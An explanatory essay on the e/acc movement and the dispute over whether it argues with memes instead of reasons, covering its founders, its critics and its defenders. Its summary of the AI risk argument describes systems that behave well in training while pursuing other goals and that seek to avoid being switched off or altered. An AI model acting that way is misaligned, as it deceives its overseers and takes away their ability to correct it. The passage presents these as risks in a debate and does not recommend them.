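# The charge that effective accelerationism runs on memes rather than arguments

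## What effective accelerationism is and how the quarrel began

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), is a pro-technology movement that began on Twitter, now X, in 2022. Its adherents want technology to progress as fast as possible, above all artificial intelligence (AI), and they trust markets and competition more than regulators to direct it. The name plays on effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and that funded much early work on the dangers of AI. The chief critics of e/acc are people who fear those dangers, many of them effective altruists. They complain that accelerationists win followers with memes (ideas, jokes and slogans that spread by copying) and don't answer the arguments that AI is dangerous. Accelerationists reply that culture is a legitimate place to compete, and that the jokes have arguments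 behind them.

### Origins

The founders were a handful of pseudonymous Twitter users, many of them employees of large technology companies. They began meeting during the Covid pandemic in Twitter Spaces, the site's live audio rooms, as Nadia Asparouhova recounts in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* (2024). One of them, bayeslord, later remembered sessions of five or ten people, perhaps twenty, at three or four in the morning. Another, Beff Jezos, whose pseudonym is a pun on Jeff Bezos, recalled that the group had bonded over mocking effective altruists and AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI from doing harm. Both men made these remarks in a Space in early 2023, recorded in an unofficial transcript, diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023).

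The label came out of a short exchange of tweets, preserved in *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)*, an entry in the online meme encyclopedia Know Your Meme. In a screenshot dated 31 May 2022, a user called @creatine_cycle announced that he had "just invented a new philosophy with the boys" and tagged @zestular, @BasedBeff and @bayeslord. @zestular, who also went by swarthy, replied with the name e/acc, short for effective accelerationism. On 1 June Beff Jezos defined it as what results when machine-learning engineers "have had enough of technocrats and authoritarians" who want to be the gatekeepers of AI, and invited readers to "help unleash the beast, or get out of the way". In the 2023 Space he described the name as a way to "troll" effective altruists and said he thought "Zesty" had come up with it, which fits the screenshot.

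Longer texts soon followed. On 31 May, Swarthy published the movement's first essay, a newsletter post that set the aim of making a "technocapital singularity" more likely, meaning a runaway point in the joint growth of technology and markets, so that consciousness could flourish afterwards. The post acknowledged that advancing technology makes it easier to extinguish all conscious life in this corner of the universe, though it did not single out AI as the cause, and it added that trying to stall progress carries risks too. On 10 July 2022, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a fuller statement of principles that derives the programme from thermodynamics and evolution.

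The word "accelerationism" was much older. The British philosopher Nick Land, who led a circle of theorists at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, saw capitalism as an autonomous force that remakes society and would end in machines surpassing and eliminating humanity. Effective accelerationists keep part of this picture, and *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* credits Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. They attach a hopeful purpose to it: material abundance, and the spread of intelligent life, human or otherwise, beyond Earth. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who joined the founders in the 2023 Space, put the difference in homelier terms. Most accelerationists of left and right, he said, want to speed things up in order to break them, whereas he wanted more growth because fifty years of stagnation had made people poorer and politics meaner. (Far-right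 extremists who hope to hasten social collapse by violence also call themselves accelerationists. They share the word with e/acc and not the programme.)

### The argument that AI could be catastrophic

The worry that accelerationists set out to mock was already years old. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, turned to it in 2005. LessWrong, a forum that grew out of a blog Yudkowsky started with the economist Robin Hanson, became the main place to discuss it. The forum's regulars call themselves rationalists, and many effective altruists came to share their concern. Versions of the argument differ in detail but share the following core.

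1. Developers will probably build AI systems far more capable than people at the activities that give humans their power over the world, such as science, planning and persuasion.
2. High intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. This is the orthogonality thesis, which owes its name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. "Intelligence" here means skill at reaching goals, whatever those goals are, so a very capable AI need not value people.
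3. Nobody knows how to give such a system the right goals reliably. What people value is complicated and hard to write down. Training also rewards behaviour that looks right to the trainers, and a system can behave well in training while pursuing something else.
4. Nearly any goal gives a capable agent reason to acquire resources and to avoid being switched off or altered, because both help with almost everything. Theorists call this instrumental convergence.
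5. An AI with the wrong goals and superior abilities could therefore disempower or kill humanity. It would need no malice to do so, and people might not get a second attempt.

The first four steps are premises and the fifth is the conclusion. No policy follows from the conclusion alone. The case for a pause or a regulation also requires that slowing down would reduce the danger by enough to outweigh the benefits people would lose in the meantime. A critic can reject a premise, for instance by arguing that superhuman systems are remote, that intelligence tends to bring decent values with it, or that many competing AIs would hold one another in check. A critic can also accept that the danger is real but dispute the proposed policy. Remarks about the temperament or motives of the people who make the argument do not address either the premises or the policy.

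Human misuse is a separate worry, often raised alongside this one. A contributor to *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, an undated thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that nuclear weapons are hard to obtain while state-of-the-art AI is comparatively easy to get, so harm becomes more likely as more people gain access. This argument doesn't depend on the orthogonality thesis, because the bad goals belong to the humans.

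Accelerationists did not reject safety work as such. Bayeslord said he did not want to see "a single tweet" claiming that e/acc opposes research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. He called such research valuable "reliability engineering" and said at the same time that he wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose". The quarrel was about how large the danger is and who should have the authority to slow AI development.

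### Doomers, decels and a badge

Two labels were central to these exchanges. A "doomer" is someone who thinks AI may well cause human extinction. The term is usually hostile, and the founders also used it to suggest a state of mind. In the Space, Jezos spoke of gifted friends who had become depressed and "doomerpilled" after reading too much on LessWrong. "Decel", short for "decelerationist", is what accelerationists call people who want AI slowed or regulated. They also apply it to supporters of degrowth, who want less production and consumption to protect the environment. The word therefore groups people who object to economic growth in general with people who may welcome nearly every technology except an AI that nobody can control.

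Calling someone a "decel" also implies a claim about their motives. In the Space, Jezos argued that people who want to slow technology want to control it. He reasoned that a fast-changing system has too much variance to steer from above, so anyone who hopes to steer it must first suppress the variance. Deceleration and the pursuit of control, he concluded, "are the same goal". That rules reduce experiment and make central control easier is a real claim about regulation, but his inference from it to what regulators and safety researchers want is much weaker. A person can favour a slower pace because of step 5 above without wanting to control anything, and Jezos gave no evidence that such people are rare.

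Supporters added "e/acc" to their Twitter display names, where it appeared on every post, and to their profile descriptions. According to The New Atlantis, the movement caught the attention of technology figures including Andreessen, Garry Tan, who is president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, and co-founders of the software companies Notion and Intercom. Andreessen and Tan both put the tag on their profiles. In early 2023, Andreessen told the founders he was "not sure if I'm a full effective accelerationist", gave his case for growth, and asked whether that was e/acc. "Nailed it," Jezos answered. So someone could join with only a general belief in progress, without holding any view about thermodynamics or the five steps.

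### 2023: the quarrel goes public

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, showed the public what AI could do, and people outside the field began to share specialists' worries about it. Within about a year, the dispute had moved from Twitter to the national press.

- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter that called on AI laboratories to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If they would not, it asked governments to impose a moratorium. More than a thousand people signed at the outset, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.
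- May 2023: The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, issued a statement warning of the "risk of extinction from AI". Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed it.
- October 2023: Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", an essay in praise of technology and growth that several newspapers took as a statement of e/acc views.
- November 2023: OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, who was back in the post within a week.
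- December 2023: Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and former Google engineer.

The March letter, signed by famous people, gave accelerationists a concrete proposal to oppose. It also made their style matter in practice. In a Space that month, the musician Grimes, who moves in technology circles, warned the founders that their tone was "freaking people out" and pushing them to agitate for government regulation. If she was right, the movement's jokes were winning support for its opponents as well as for itself.

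Altman's removal spread the name more than any text did. Some observers saw it as the climax of a fight between effective altruists, who wanted to slow down, and accelerationists, who did not. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* attributes that framing to the media. The framing is poor evidence of the board's motives, but it still led people to pair the two movements. According to Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, a critical essay on both, "e/acc" began to enter the mainstream with the upheaval at OpenAI.

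Forbes had supported its identification of Verdon with a voice comparison by forensic specialists at the University of Colorado Denver, and it defended the disclosure, which Verdon had not wanted, as being in the public interest. He posted a photograph under his own name the next day, and critics who had been arguing with a pseudonym could now question a physicist with a public record. On 10 December the New York Times published Kevin Roose's article on the movement. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Kevin Roose explains Effective Accelerationism (e/acc) in AI* (2023) quotes his summary of the creed, that AI should move ahead "with no guardrails or gatekeepers". The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned that month against applying the motto "move fast and break things" to AI, and linked the attitude to effective acceleration by name. By the end of December Verdon had appeared on Lex Fridman's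 popular podcast.

### The first complaints about memes

When Jezos announced the movement in 2022, people immediately complained about the label. The political scientist Samo Burja said that accelerationism was "now just a buzzword", and several users asked what e/acc was supposed to mean. The earliest developed version of the charge seems to be Roman Hauksson-Neill's LessWrong question, *What's the deal with Effective Accelerationism (e/acc)*, which probably dates from between April and July 2023. This estimate rests on the Know Your Meme entry that Hauksson-Neill quoted. The entry counted the likes that a June 2022 tweet had collected in ten months, and the quoted version has "Twitter" where the entry later had "X", the name the site took in July 2023.

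Hauksson-Neill's "outside view", a judgment from the general features of a case rather than its particulars, was that most e/acc discourse "appears to be memes on Twitter", so the philosophy underneath was unlikely to be rigorous. Hauksson-Neill professed to know too little about complex systems to assess the movement's arguments, and linked to two podcasts on the subject without having listened to either. But Hauksson-Neill also summarised the thermodynamic reasoning of the July 2022 principles and asked readers whether it held up. The charge therefore began as a suspicion about the quality of e/acc's reasoning, based on the medium in which it spread, and Hauksson-Neill assumed that there was an argument to examine. Some readers examined it, including one who claimed a working knowledge of thermodynamics, explained what entropy is, and could find no connection between it and a mission to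 speed up technology.

In the Effective Altruism Forum thread, someone who had listened to Jezos and other accelerationists in a Space made a harsher version of the charge. This contributor described raising the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of inferring that something is good because nature tends towards it. By this account, the accelerationists did not address the objection and argued that fighting the universe is pointless because one will lose. The contributor called e/acc a movement "mostly driven by vibes rather than by arguments". This is one opponent's recollection of a live conversation, and the reported reply is an argument of a kind, though it is about what will happen and the objection was about what is good. Another participant found the movement's arguments "unusually bad" and advised effective altruists to ignore it. A third disagreed, because Tan and the head of Notion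 had by then adopted the label, and silence might leave people who were open to persuasion hearing only one side.

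## The critics' case: labels and slogans in place of answers

In December 2023, widely read writers took up the complaint. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, writes Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with rationalists and effective altruists. In *Open Thread 305*, one of the blog's weekly discussion posts, he said he complained a lot about accelerationists' "failure to present real arguments or respond to critiques". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and thinks advanced systems could kill everyone, provided most of the detail in an essay on Jezos published after the Forbes article.

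The charge combines four claims. Critics say that accelerationists' labels force a false choice, that a single label covers contradictory beliefs, and that the movement's leading figure insults opponents and avoids debating them. They also say that people who dismiss AI risk, whether or not they call themselves accelerationists, offer stock analogies instead of reasons. Evidence for one claim does little to support the others, and the movement could be right about AI even if it is rude and muddled.

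### A choice between two sides

Accelerationists often framed the dispute as "e/acc vs. decel". Mowshowitz thought they did so because they assumed nobody would volunteer to be a decel. He objected that the word misdescribed most of the people it targeted, whom he estimated to be in the top five per cent of the population for enthusiasm about technology. He cited a post by the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla as an example. Mowshowitz wrote that Khosla had failed to see that almost everyone worried about extinction from AI was as strongly in favour of nuclear power as Khosla was, and of most other advances too.

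His percentages are best read as figures of speech, but his point is sound. Someone can accept every step of the AI risk argument and still want more reactors, vaccines and houses. A label with only two values can't show that this person agrees with the accelerationists on most questions about technology.

Mowshowitz also wrote that if somebody asks whether you are for acceleration or a doomer, that is strong evidence that the questioner already holds the full accelerationist position, because anyone else would ask a better question. A person who must first accept or refuse a label may never get to say which premise they doubt. He thought this labeling had become much worse after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and that treating everyone outside e/acc as an enemy made conversation "completely impossible".

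Earlier in 2023, Mowshowitz himself had set out a rationale for asking people to pick a side. If scientific, technological and economic progress all depend on a single dial, which countless small decisions turn up or down, then a person who asks for one exception, however sensible, also turns the dial down for everything else. It becomes reasonable to ask which way they are turning it. But this rationale depends on the factual claim that restraining the most powerful AI systems would also hold back medicine or energy. Calling someone a "decel" takes that claim for granted, whereas an accelerationist who wanted to persuade a pro-nuclear doomer would have to defend it.

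Mowshowitz explained the movement's hostility by comparing effective altruism to Luigi and e/acc to Waluigi, Luigi's scowling rival in Nintendo's video games, who has little identity beyond being his opposite. In this comparison, e/acc urges no caution about AI because effective altruists do urge it, and so ends up defending a position that an opponent might have invented to discredit it. Mowshowitz saw something of the same relation between the two main American political parties.

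The founders recall choosing the name to annoy effective altruists, which supports part of the comparison. The comparison fits their doctrine less well, because Nick Land's accelerationism is older than effective altruism, and inverting effective altruism would not lead to the founders' ideas about thermodynamics. The comparison also doesn't show whether accelerationists are mistaken. The nickname, borrowed from a game, encourages readers to dismiss a group by type, much as "decel" does.

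### One badge for several beliefs

Mowshowitz's second complaint was that e/acc had made itself loud by grouping incompatible positions under one name, united by dislike of the other side. These positions ranged from wanting lighter regulation to not caring whether humans survive.

These positions reject different parts of the AI risk argument. One person may think superhuman AI is far off, while another expects it and trusts markets to keep it beneficial. A reader of Mowshowitz's essay posted beneath it the remarks of someone outside both camps, who thought this trust in markets was the real core of e/acc. The outsider called it a philosophy of "alignment by default", in which believers in markets don't expect acceleration to cause extinction because extinction would be a colossal economic loss. Someone content for machines to replace humanity can accept the entire argument and deny only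 that its conclusion is bad. A critic who answers one of these people has not answered the others, and another can always reply that e/acc means something else.

Mowshowitz attributed the most extreme position to Jezos. He believed that Jezos supported actions likely to kill everyone and that Jezos thought the result would be good, and he was "rather confident" that Jezos would accept that description. He added that most of the movement did not agree. Surveys, he wrote, showed that "perhaps roughly 15%" of people willing to put e/acc in their Twitter profiles endorsed such a view. He gave neither the wording of the question nor the number of people who answered it. The wording matters because a person might accept machine successors in some distant future and still be appalled by a massacre. The figure therefore supports little beyond the claim that a minority held the view. It still helps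 his case about the label, since it suggests that most people who used the label did not share the view he ascribed to the man who had done most to promote it.

Several readers thought Mowshowitz had misread Jezos. One quoted the 2022 statement of principles, in which the founders declared no particular allegiance to biological life but also said there was no need to worry about "zombie" intelligences, meaning clever machines with no inner experience, because conscious minds would outcompete them. Jezos therefore did care whether consciousness continued, and had an untested prediction about why it would. This does not rebut Mowshowitz's charge, which concerned human survival, but it does show that the disagreement had a factual part that his essay left out. Another reader blamed the tone of the debate for the fact that Mowshowitz had spent a long time on it without coming across a central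 premise of the other side.

His advice to the moderate majority was to drop the label, say which position they held, and give their reasons for it.

### Insults and declined debates

Mowshowitz wrote that accelerationists continually attacked people who disagreed with them, described them as members of cults and demanded that others treat them as criminals. He was answering the writer Mike Solana, who had called e/acc just a funny meme. Mowshowitz replied that memes do not write manifestos or put badges of loyalty in people's profiles. One of his readers objected that groups of people who share a meme do all of these things.

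The most specific evidence concerns debates that Jezos turned down. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast of long interviews with researchers, offered to debate him. By Mowshowitz's account, Jezos refused and accused Patel of being a cryptocurrency grifter trying to inflate the price of worthless coins. Patel then offered to livestream the debate without a moderator, so that nobody could complain of unfair treatment. Jezos declined again, although he had earlier been eager to appear on Patel's podcast. He had previously backed out of a debate with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the May 2023 statement on extinction.

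Mowshowitz called this a pattern, but he cites only two cases. He is an opponent who took part in neither, and he reports no explanation from Jezos for withdrawing from the debate with Hendrycks. By Mowshowitz's account, Jezos attacked Patel's motives with an accusation that had no bearing on AI. But Jezos did agree to face Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, and the two talked for more than two and a half hours in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer*.

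Yudkowsky had his own doubts about a debate with Jezos. As far as he could tell, they agreed about which actions would lead to which outcomes, and differed only in that Jezos welcomed an outcome Yudkowsky thought terrible. Mowshowitz agreed. If they are right, this weakens the complaint that Jezos left the AI risk argument unanswered, because he would have nothing to refute if he accepted the argument and liked its conclusion. He would instead need to defend his values to his critics. A commenter on the essay replied that a debate that established even this would have been worth holding.

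Leahy talks about e/acc and Jezos for only a little over two minutes in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Connor Leahy* (2024), a collection of footage and interviews from the day of the debate. He then spends about ten minutes on entropy, life and morality. According to the episode's description, he describes life as a process that "rides entropy" and distinguishes between questions of knowledge, decision and taste within morality. The description links this distinction to Hume's guillotine, the rule against deriving an "ought" from an "is". Accelerationists had already met a similar objection in a Twitter Space. The description contains no charge that e/acc lacks arguments. The programme's hosts considered both e/acc and the belief that AI threatens human existence "quite extreme".

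Critics could be personally hostile too. An effective altruist who wrote a long and otherwise careful response to e/acc in 2024 divided its supporters into the naive and the "basically evil", and refused to argue with anyone who would accept human extinction. But prominent critics took Jezos's side when Forbes revealed his identity. Mowshowitz condemned Forbes. Alexander, who had been through a similar exposure, wrote in *Open Thread 305* that he disagreed with Jezos on the issues but that revealing his identity was unacceptable. He blocked the journalist on X, promised not to link to Forbes for at least a year and said he would never give its reporters an interview. In the same passage, he made his remark about accelerationists' failure to present real arguments and added that they were still doing better than the media.

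### Coffee, halibut and chain reactions

Alexander's longest treatment of bad arguments about AI is an essay from April 2024, which does not name e/acc. It criticises an argument he had heard from many people, some of whom he respected, that AI will be harmless because something else people once feared never led to disaster. Their usual examples were overpopulation and global cooling. A social media thread about coffee prompted the essay. Alexander summarised the thread as saying that people once worried about coffee, we now know that coffee is safe, and therefore AI will be safe. He called this the "coffeepocalypse".

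His parody uses the same reasoning to argue that because someone once wrongly believed halibut were not a kind of fish, AI is also a kind of fish. The argument fails because a mistake about halibut has no connection with AI. The coffee argument needs such a connection too, and he found none in the thread.

Alexander tried to find a principle behind the coffee example. One possibility was that most technologies turn out well, but people use overpopulation and global cooling in the same way, and neither is a technology. Another was that the world has never ended, so people who predict doom have a very poor record. But those who feared overpopulation predicted mass death rather than the end of the world, and mass death has happened many times. Alexander listed the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS. A principle about doomsday would also not explain why people chose coffee as an example.

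Then Alexander noticed a similar argument on his own side. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI risk, had pointed out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than twenty-four hours before Leo Szilard discovered how one could work. Alexander had found this a helpful caution against being sure that superintelligence is impossible. But an opponent could rephrase it as the claim that one thing turned out to be possible, so superintelligent AI is possible too. He could not easily say why that was better than the coffee argument, and several defences he tested would support both.

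An example might teach humility by showing that confident people can be wrong. But it refutes only someone who claims complete certainty, and few people do. It does not always justify humility, either. A person who doubts that they will win the lottery need not reconsider on hearing that somebody once did.

An example might also work by reminding readers of similar cases. Coffee would call to mind the panics over marijuana and violent video games, and Rutherford the many other inventions that experts wrongly ruled out. But opposite cases are just as easy to find. People worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and the opioid OxyContin, and those who called perpetual motion impossible were right. To use either set of cases properly, one would have to show whether false alarms or ignored warnings are more common. Alexander thought nobody had done this and that it might be impossible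 in principle. He also admitted that requiring it would rule out most public argument.

The last defence treats the example as one small piece of evidence among many. Here, he argued, everything depends on how the speaker found it. Good tanks are some reason to expect Russia to win its war in Ukraine if an impartial observer happens to mention them. They are almost none if the speaker went looking for Russian advantages, since any large army will have some. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes the reasoning exact:

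odds of danger after the example = odds before × (chance of hearing the example if AI is dangerous ÷ chance of hearing it if AI is safe)

History contains so many false alarms that a determined speaker will find one whether AI is dangerous or safe. The chance of finding one is close to 1 in both cases, so the ratio of the two chances is also close to 1, and the odds that AI is dangerous barely change. The same reasoning applies to the Rutherford example, with "possible" and "impossible" in place of "dangerous" and "safe". Alexander thought that even a past fear picked at random would count for little compared with the more direct evidence about AI. He concluded that he did not know what people who used the coffee argument were thinking, and asked readers to tell him if they caught him arguing the same way.

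One of his readers proposed a better candidate for the missing principle, namely that most threats do not materialise when the people describing them stand to gain from being believed. Sensible people do apply this rule, to salesmen for example, and it would explain why people who make the coffee argument so often hint at the character of those who worry. But applying it requires evidence about who gains. Another reader thought that comparisons with moral panics answered some everyday complaints about AI but not the warnings of Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who have worked on the technology. This reader suggested that their concern was closer to the alarm that scientists on the Manhattan Project felt about the atomic bomb.

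### Whether the old alarms were false

The coffee argument also relies on the premise that the earlier fears were groundless, which Alexander doubted even for coffee. According to the thread, kings and queens had seen coffee houses as breeding grounds for revolution. He replied that coffee-house organising did contribute to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688 and to the French Revolution.

In October 2025 the blogger algon33, in *the doomers were right*, extended this to the rest of the usual examples. The essay notes that the AI pioneer Yann LeCun had compared fears of AI doom to fears of coffee, and that Daniel Jeffries had defended the argument. It argues that machines did put textile workers out of work, that books did weaken the ability to recite epics from memory, and that television and the internet damaged people's capacity to read difficult texts. The essay offers no measurements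 of these effects, and the claim about reading is the most open to dispute. But the textile workers alone show that the usual examples include accurate alarms as well as false ones.

algon33 did not conclude that people should have stopped the changes. The old pessimists often exaggerated: they foretold the destruction of society where "more rebels" would have been accurate. Most of the innovations were worth their costs, in the essay's judgment, although people of the past, with different values, might look at modern life and think it poorer. That leaves an accelerationist with a more defensible argument than the one about coffee. Warnings about technology are often correct about the harm and wrong about the balance, because they miss the benefits. The argument works when people survive to enjoy the benefits, and so it gives little comfort about extinction.

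The record is also hard to judge because a warning that leads people to prevent a disaster can look mistaken afterwards. Readers of Alexander's essay brought up the ozone layer and the year 2000 computer bug, which people now cite as scares that came to nothing. Governments restricted the chemicals that destroy ozone, and companies spent heavily on repairing their software. The computer bug is a less clear example, however. One reader recalled that many small businesses had done nothing about it and came to little harm, but could not explain why.

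### The dam builder

Alexander had earlier made a related point with a parable about a man who plans to build a dam. A critic raises a specific engineering objection about the brittleness of its polymers. The builder responds by talking grandly about technology and the human spirit, and calls the critic a "Nervous Nellie". He could give the same reply whether the dam was sound or about to burst, so it doesn't help anyone judge his design. Alexander later said he meant the story to show that a line of argument can fail, and so to push people towards something more sophisticated.

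The effective altruist who answered e/acc in 2024 stated a more sophisticated version of the accelerationists' case on their behalf. The argument is that there are two respectable ways to reason about an uncertain future. One is to start with a reference class, the group of past cases that the new one belongs to, and depart from its record only in careful steps. The other is to produce specific evidence about the case in hand, as the engineer who criticized the dam did in the parable. People who fear AI say that it is an exception to the generally happy record of technology, but they support this with abstract reasoning about minds and goals. On this view, they can't compare themselves to the engineer, because the builder could reasonably have dismissed a critic who offered only abstract reasoning about dams.

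The same writer gave two replies. The first was that requiring hard data about a technology that does not yet exist would rule out nearly all planning for large dangers. People try to prevent nuclear war, for example, without waiting for a controlled trial. The second was that AI can be compared both with earlier technologies and with encounters between unequal groups. Technology has improved almost every tracked measure of human health and welfare, but it has often gone badly for those who had less of it, such as colonised peoples and animals in factory farms. Weaker groups that regained some freedom usually did so through their numbers or the mercy of the stronger. The writer granted that the record of technology is cleaner evidence, but thought the history of unequal encounters was a closer match because a superintelligence would surpass people in mind as well as in tools.

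## The accelerationists' case for fighting with memes

Guillaume Verdon, the man behind Beff Jezos, never denied that he was trying to make ideas spread. In December 2023, weeks after Forbes named him, he described his method in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*). He said he and his friends had been engineering "high memetic fitness packets of information" to suit the algorithms that determine what people see. He thought this was sensible work for an engineer because of how he believed technology comes about.

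### Culture and what gets built

Verdon gave his reasons most plainly in a Twitter Space on 4 February 2024. AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos* (2024) has a rough machine transcript. Memes, he said, are "upstream of capital and technology". He argued that engineers who work only on machines leave other people to shape the culture, and that culture influences which technologies people buy, vote for and produce. He compared this to a supply chain attack, in which hackers get into a product by tampering with a component its makers got from someone else. He called his own work memetic warfare "for the betterment of humankind".

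Some of this is hard to dispute. Germany closed its last nuclear plants in 2023 after decades of public opposition, and better reactor design would not have saved them. Anyone who wants to build something the public fears has a reason to address the fear. But technology also shapes opinion, since ChatGPT changed what people thought about AI more than any earlier meme had. Verdon made a more moderate claim in the Fridman interview, describing technology, capital and memes as systems "coupled with one another".

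Verdon also believed that optimism could be self-fulfilling. He called this "hyperstition", a term from Nick Land's circle for an idea that helps bring about what it describes. He said that in late 2021 and early 2022 pessimism about the future was spreading like a virus because algorithms amplified it, and that people who expect a worse future make one more likely. So he set out to build a movement of "viral optimism". Fridman quoted his description of e/acc as a "memetic optimism virus". Verdon wanted it to have many variants, which he called forks, after the copies programmers make of one another's code, so that it would be "very hard to pinpoint and stop".

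Some beliefs do help make themselves true. A founder who expects to fail won't start a company, and investors who expect a slump can cause one. Such beliefs work where the outcome depends on whether people try. But if the AI risk argument is right, the danger lies in the system's goals, which its builders' confidence does nothing to correct. Their confidence might even lead them to check less carefully. So hyperstition is a better reason for optimism about fusion power than about an AI that nobody knows how to control.

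In the Space, Verdon also talked again about the depression he had mentioned in 2023. He said some friends of friends in and around effective altruism had taken their own lives, and he blamed their ideas. The anecdote doesn't establish that cause, and a belief can be terrible to live with and still be true. But it helps explain why he saw cheering people up as a mission.

The movement used humour deliberately. Verdon told Fridman that the group had grown quickly because it "camouflaged" serious claims in jokes, and that "it's very hard to argue with a cartoon frog" and take yourself seriously. He agreed with Fridman's suggestion that memes could also make a discussion less rigorous, and said Twitter's feed was a poor place for careful thought because "you get rewarded for polarization". He admitted that the movement was trying to polarise the technology world, but said the purpose was to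 start a conversation in which the two sides could find the best position together. Now that e/acc was large enough, he hoped to hold serious debates.

On this account, memes get people's attention first, and arguments follow. This is a respectable defence that advertisers and political campaigners would recognise. But a joke that is hard to argue with protects a false idea just as well as a true one, and people whom a movement has polarised may not want to work with anyone to find the best position.

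### A counterweight to gloom

In her New Atlantis essay, Asparouhova explained why this optimism appealed to people who had nothing to do with AI. In her account, the technology industry had long thought it was beloved, and growing complaints about San Francisco rents, loneliness and damaged attention did not trouble it much. After Donald Trump won the 2016 presidential election, legislators partly blamed technology companies, and many people in the industry lost their sense of what their work was for. Jezos told a Twitter Space that engineers at large companies had come to feel "self-hatred", and that he had thought, "let's make an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes".

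Asparouhova found the new fears about AI odd because they came early and from engineers. Carlota Perez, a scholar of technological revolutions, had described a recurring pattern in which engineers champion an invention, investors rush in, a bubble bursts, and society reckons with the consequences only afterward. With AI, some of the engineers were already reckoning with the consequences before anyone could show that harm had been done. Asparouhova suggested that the big laboratories might be courting regulators, that people who like formal models might be drawn to turning social problems into calculations, and that an industry in a slump might enjoy being important enough to regulate. She left out the simplest explanation, that some of the engineers had examined the argument for danger and found it convincing.

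Her essay is better as an account of why people liked e/acc than as a defence of its view of AI. She called the movement a "cultural mirror" and conceded that its founders could let their love of memes overshadow their substance. She also borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's distinction between definite optimists, who have a plan for a better future, and indefinite optimists, who expect things to improve without knowing how. She thought indefinite optimism had got the industry into trouble. In one of her examples, a programmer taught a homeless man to code in 2013 and they built an app together, but two years later the man was still homeless and no longer coding. She hoped e/acc signalled a turn towards definite plans, though she said it had no agenda yet.

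The investor Joe Lonsdale made a similar case using science fiction. In the notes to his podcast episode *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, he wrote that societies work towards the stories they tell about themselves. He said that inspiring science fiction came before the space and digital ages, and that public opinion of technology soured when the genre turned dystopian. But he placed the inspiring period fifty years ago, when astronauts had already walked on the Moon, and he did not rule out that film-makers turned gloomy because their audiences had.

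Verdon took the counterweight argument further, telling Fridman that if nobody were working on AI safety, "I think I would be a proponent of it". He said that he wanted to shift the range of opinion in Silicon Valley and that the real optimum is "always somewhere in the middle". His slogans, then, deliberately overshoot, as people do when they haggle, so a listener who knows this can't take "accelerate" as his estimate of how dangerous AI is. The strategy also assumes that people in the industry were too worried about AI in particular. The two sides dispute exactly that assumption, and a general gloom about technology isn't enough to establish it.

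### Only a joke

Mike Solana, who edits the technology publication Pirate Wires, offered a much lighter defence. In Pirate Wires (2023), the day after the Forbes article, he called e/acc a "plucky, pro-technology meme community" with a "joke name". He stressed that Jezos had little power, with an early-stage start-up and 50,000 followers. Elsewhere he said e/acc was not even a movement. Playing down e/acc's importance strengthened his argument that Forbes had no public-interest reason to expose Jezos.

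Mowshowitz replied that memes do not write manifestos or demand that people declare which side they are on. Verdon's own comments support Mowshowitz. Verdon told Fridman that executives at AI companies "really cared what our community thought" about their moves, and that anonymous accounts like his helped to keep the powerful in check. This conflicts with Solana's view of how much Verdon's account mattered.

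Still, many people did call themselves accelerationists for fun, and a critic who reads every meme as a serious argument will misjudge them. Verdon said that the movement enjoyed "meta-irony", in which onlookers can't tell whether a speaker is serious. Members talked of thermodynamics as their god, he said, but they had no ceremonies or robes. But this style lets speakers decide afterwards whether a remark was a claim. One LessWrong reader complained that Jezos obscured his point with so much irony and jargon that the same passage could mean he cared about consciousness or ignored it.

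### The critics' own slogans

Accelerationists could also say that their opponents fought in much the same way. Solana thought effective altruism looked increasingly like a cult. Verdon called pessimism a mind virus and suspected that talk of doom suited large AI companies, because it might bring regulations that smaller rivals could not afford to meet. People who fear AI have catchphrases too, such as "p(doom)", shorthand for the probability of catastrophe. Studio Dirt includes effective altruists, doomers, decels and "safetycels" in a long list of labels, and repeats a Twitter joke that these labels are "pronouns for tech people".

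Some critics do put abuse before argument. When Jezos announced the movement, Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who often criticises the industry, called its members "absolutely bonkers" and complained of their "god complex". In October 2023, the day after Andreessen published his manifesto, Munger (2023), in *Accelerationism is Terrorism*, a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, called the manifesto's content "far too stupid to engage with". He attributed the manifesto to the interests of its author, whose venture capital firm didn't want regulation. He also called accelerationism terrorism, though he said in a footnote that he was not accusing e/acc of white supremacy.

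He did engage with the manifesto a little. He asked why people would need to "fulfill" a supposed law of accelerating returns if it were a law of nature, and he answered the praise of markets by pointing out that large, hierarchical firms organise much of the economy. Some of his readers were still unimpressed. One said the leaps of logic left them "breathless", and another told him he had lost the ability to communicate because of his distress. An engineer who had also worked as a programmer disputed his claim that programmers have no contact with physical reality.

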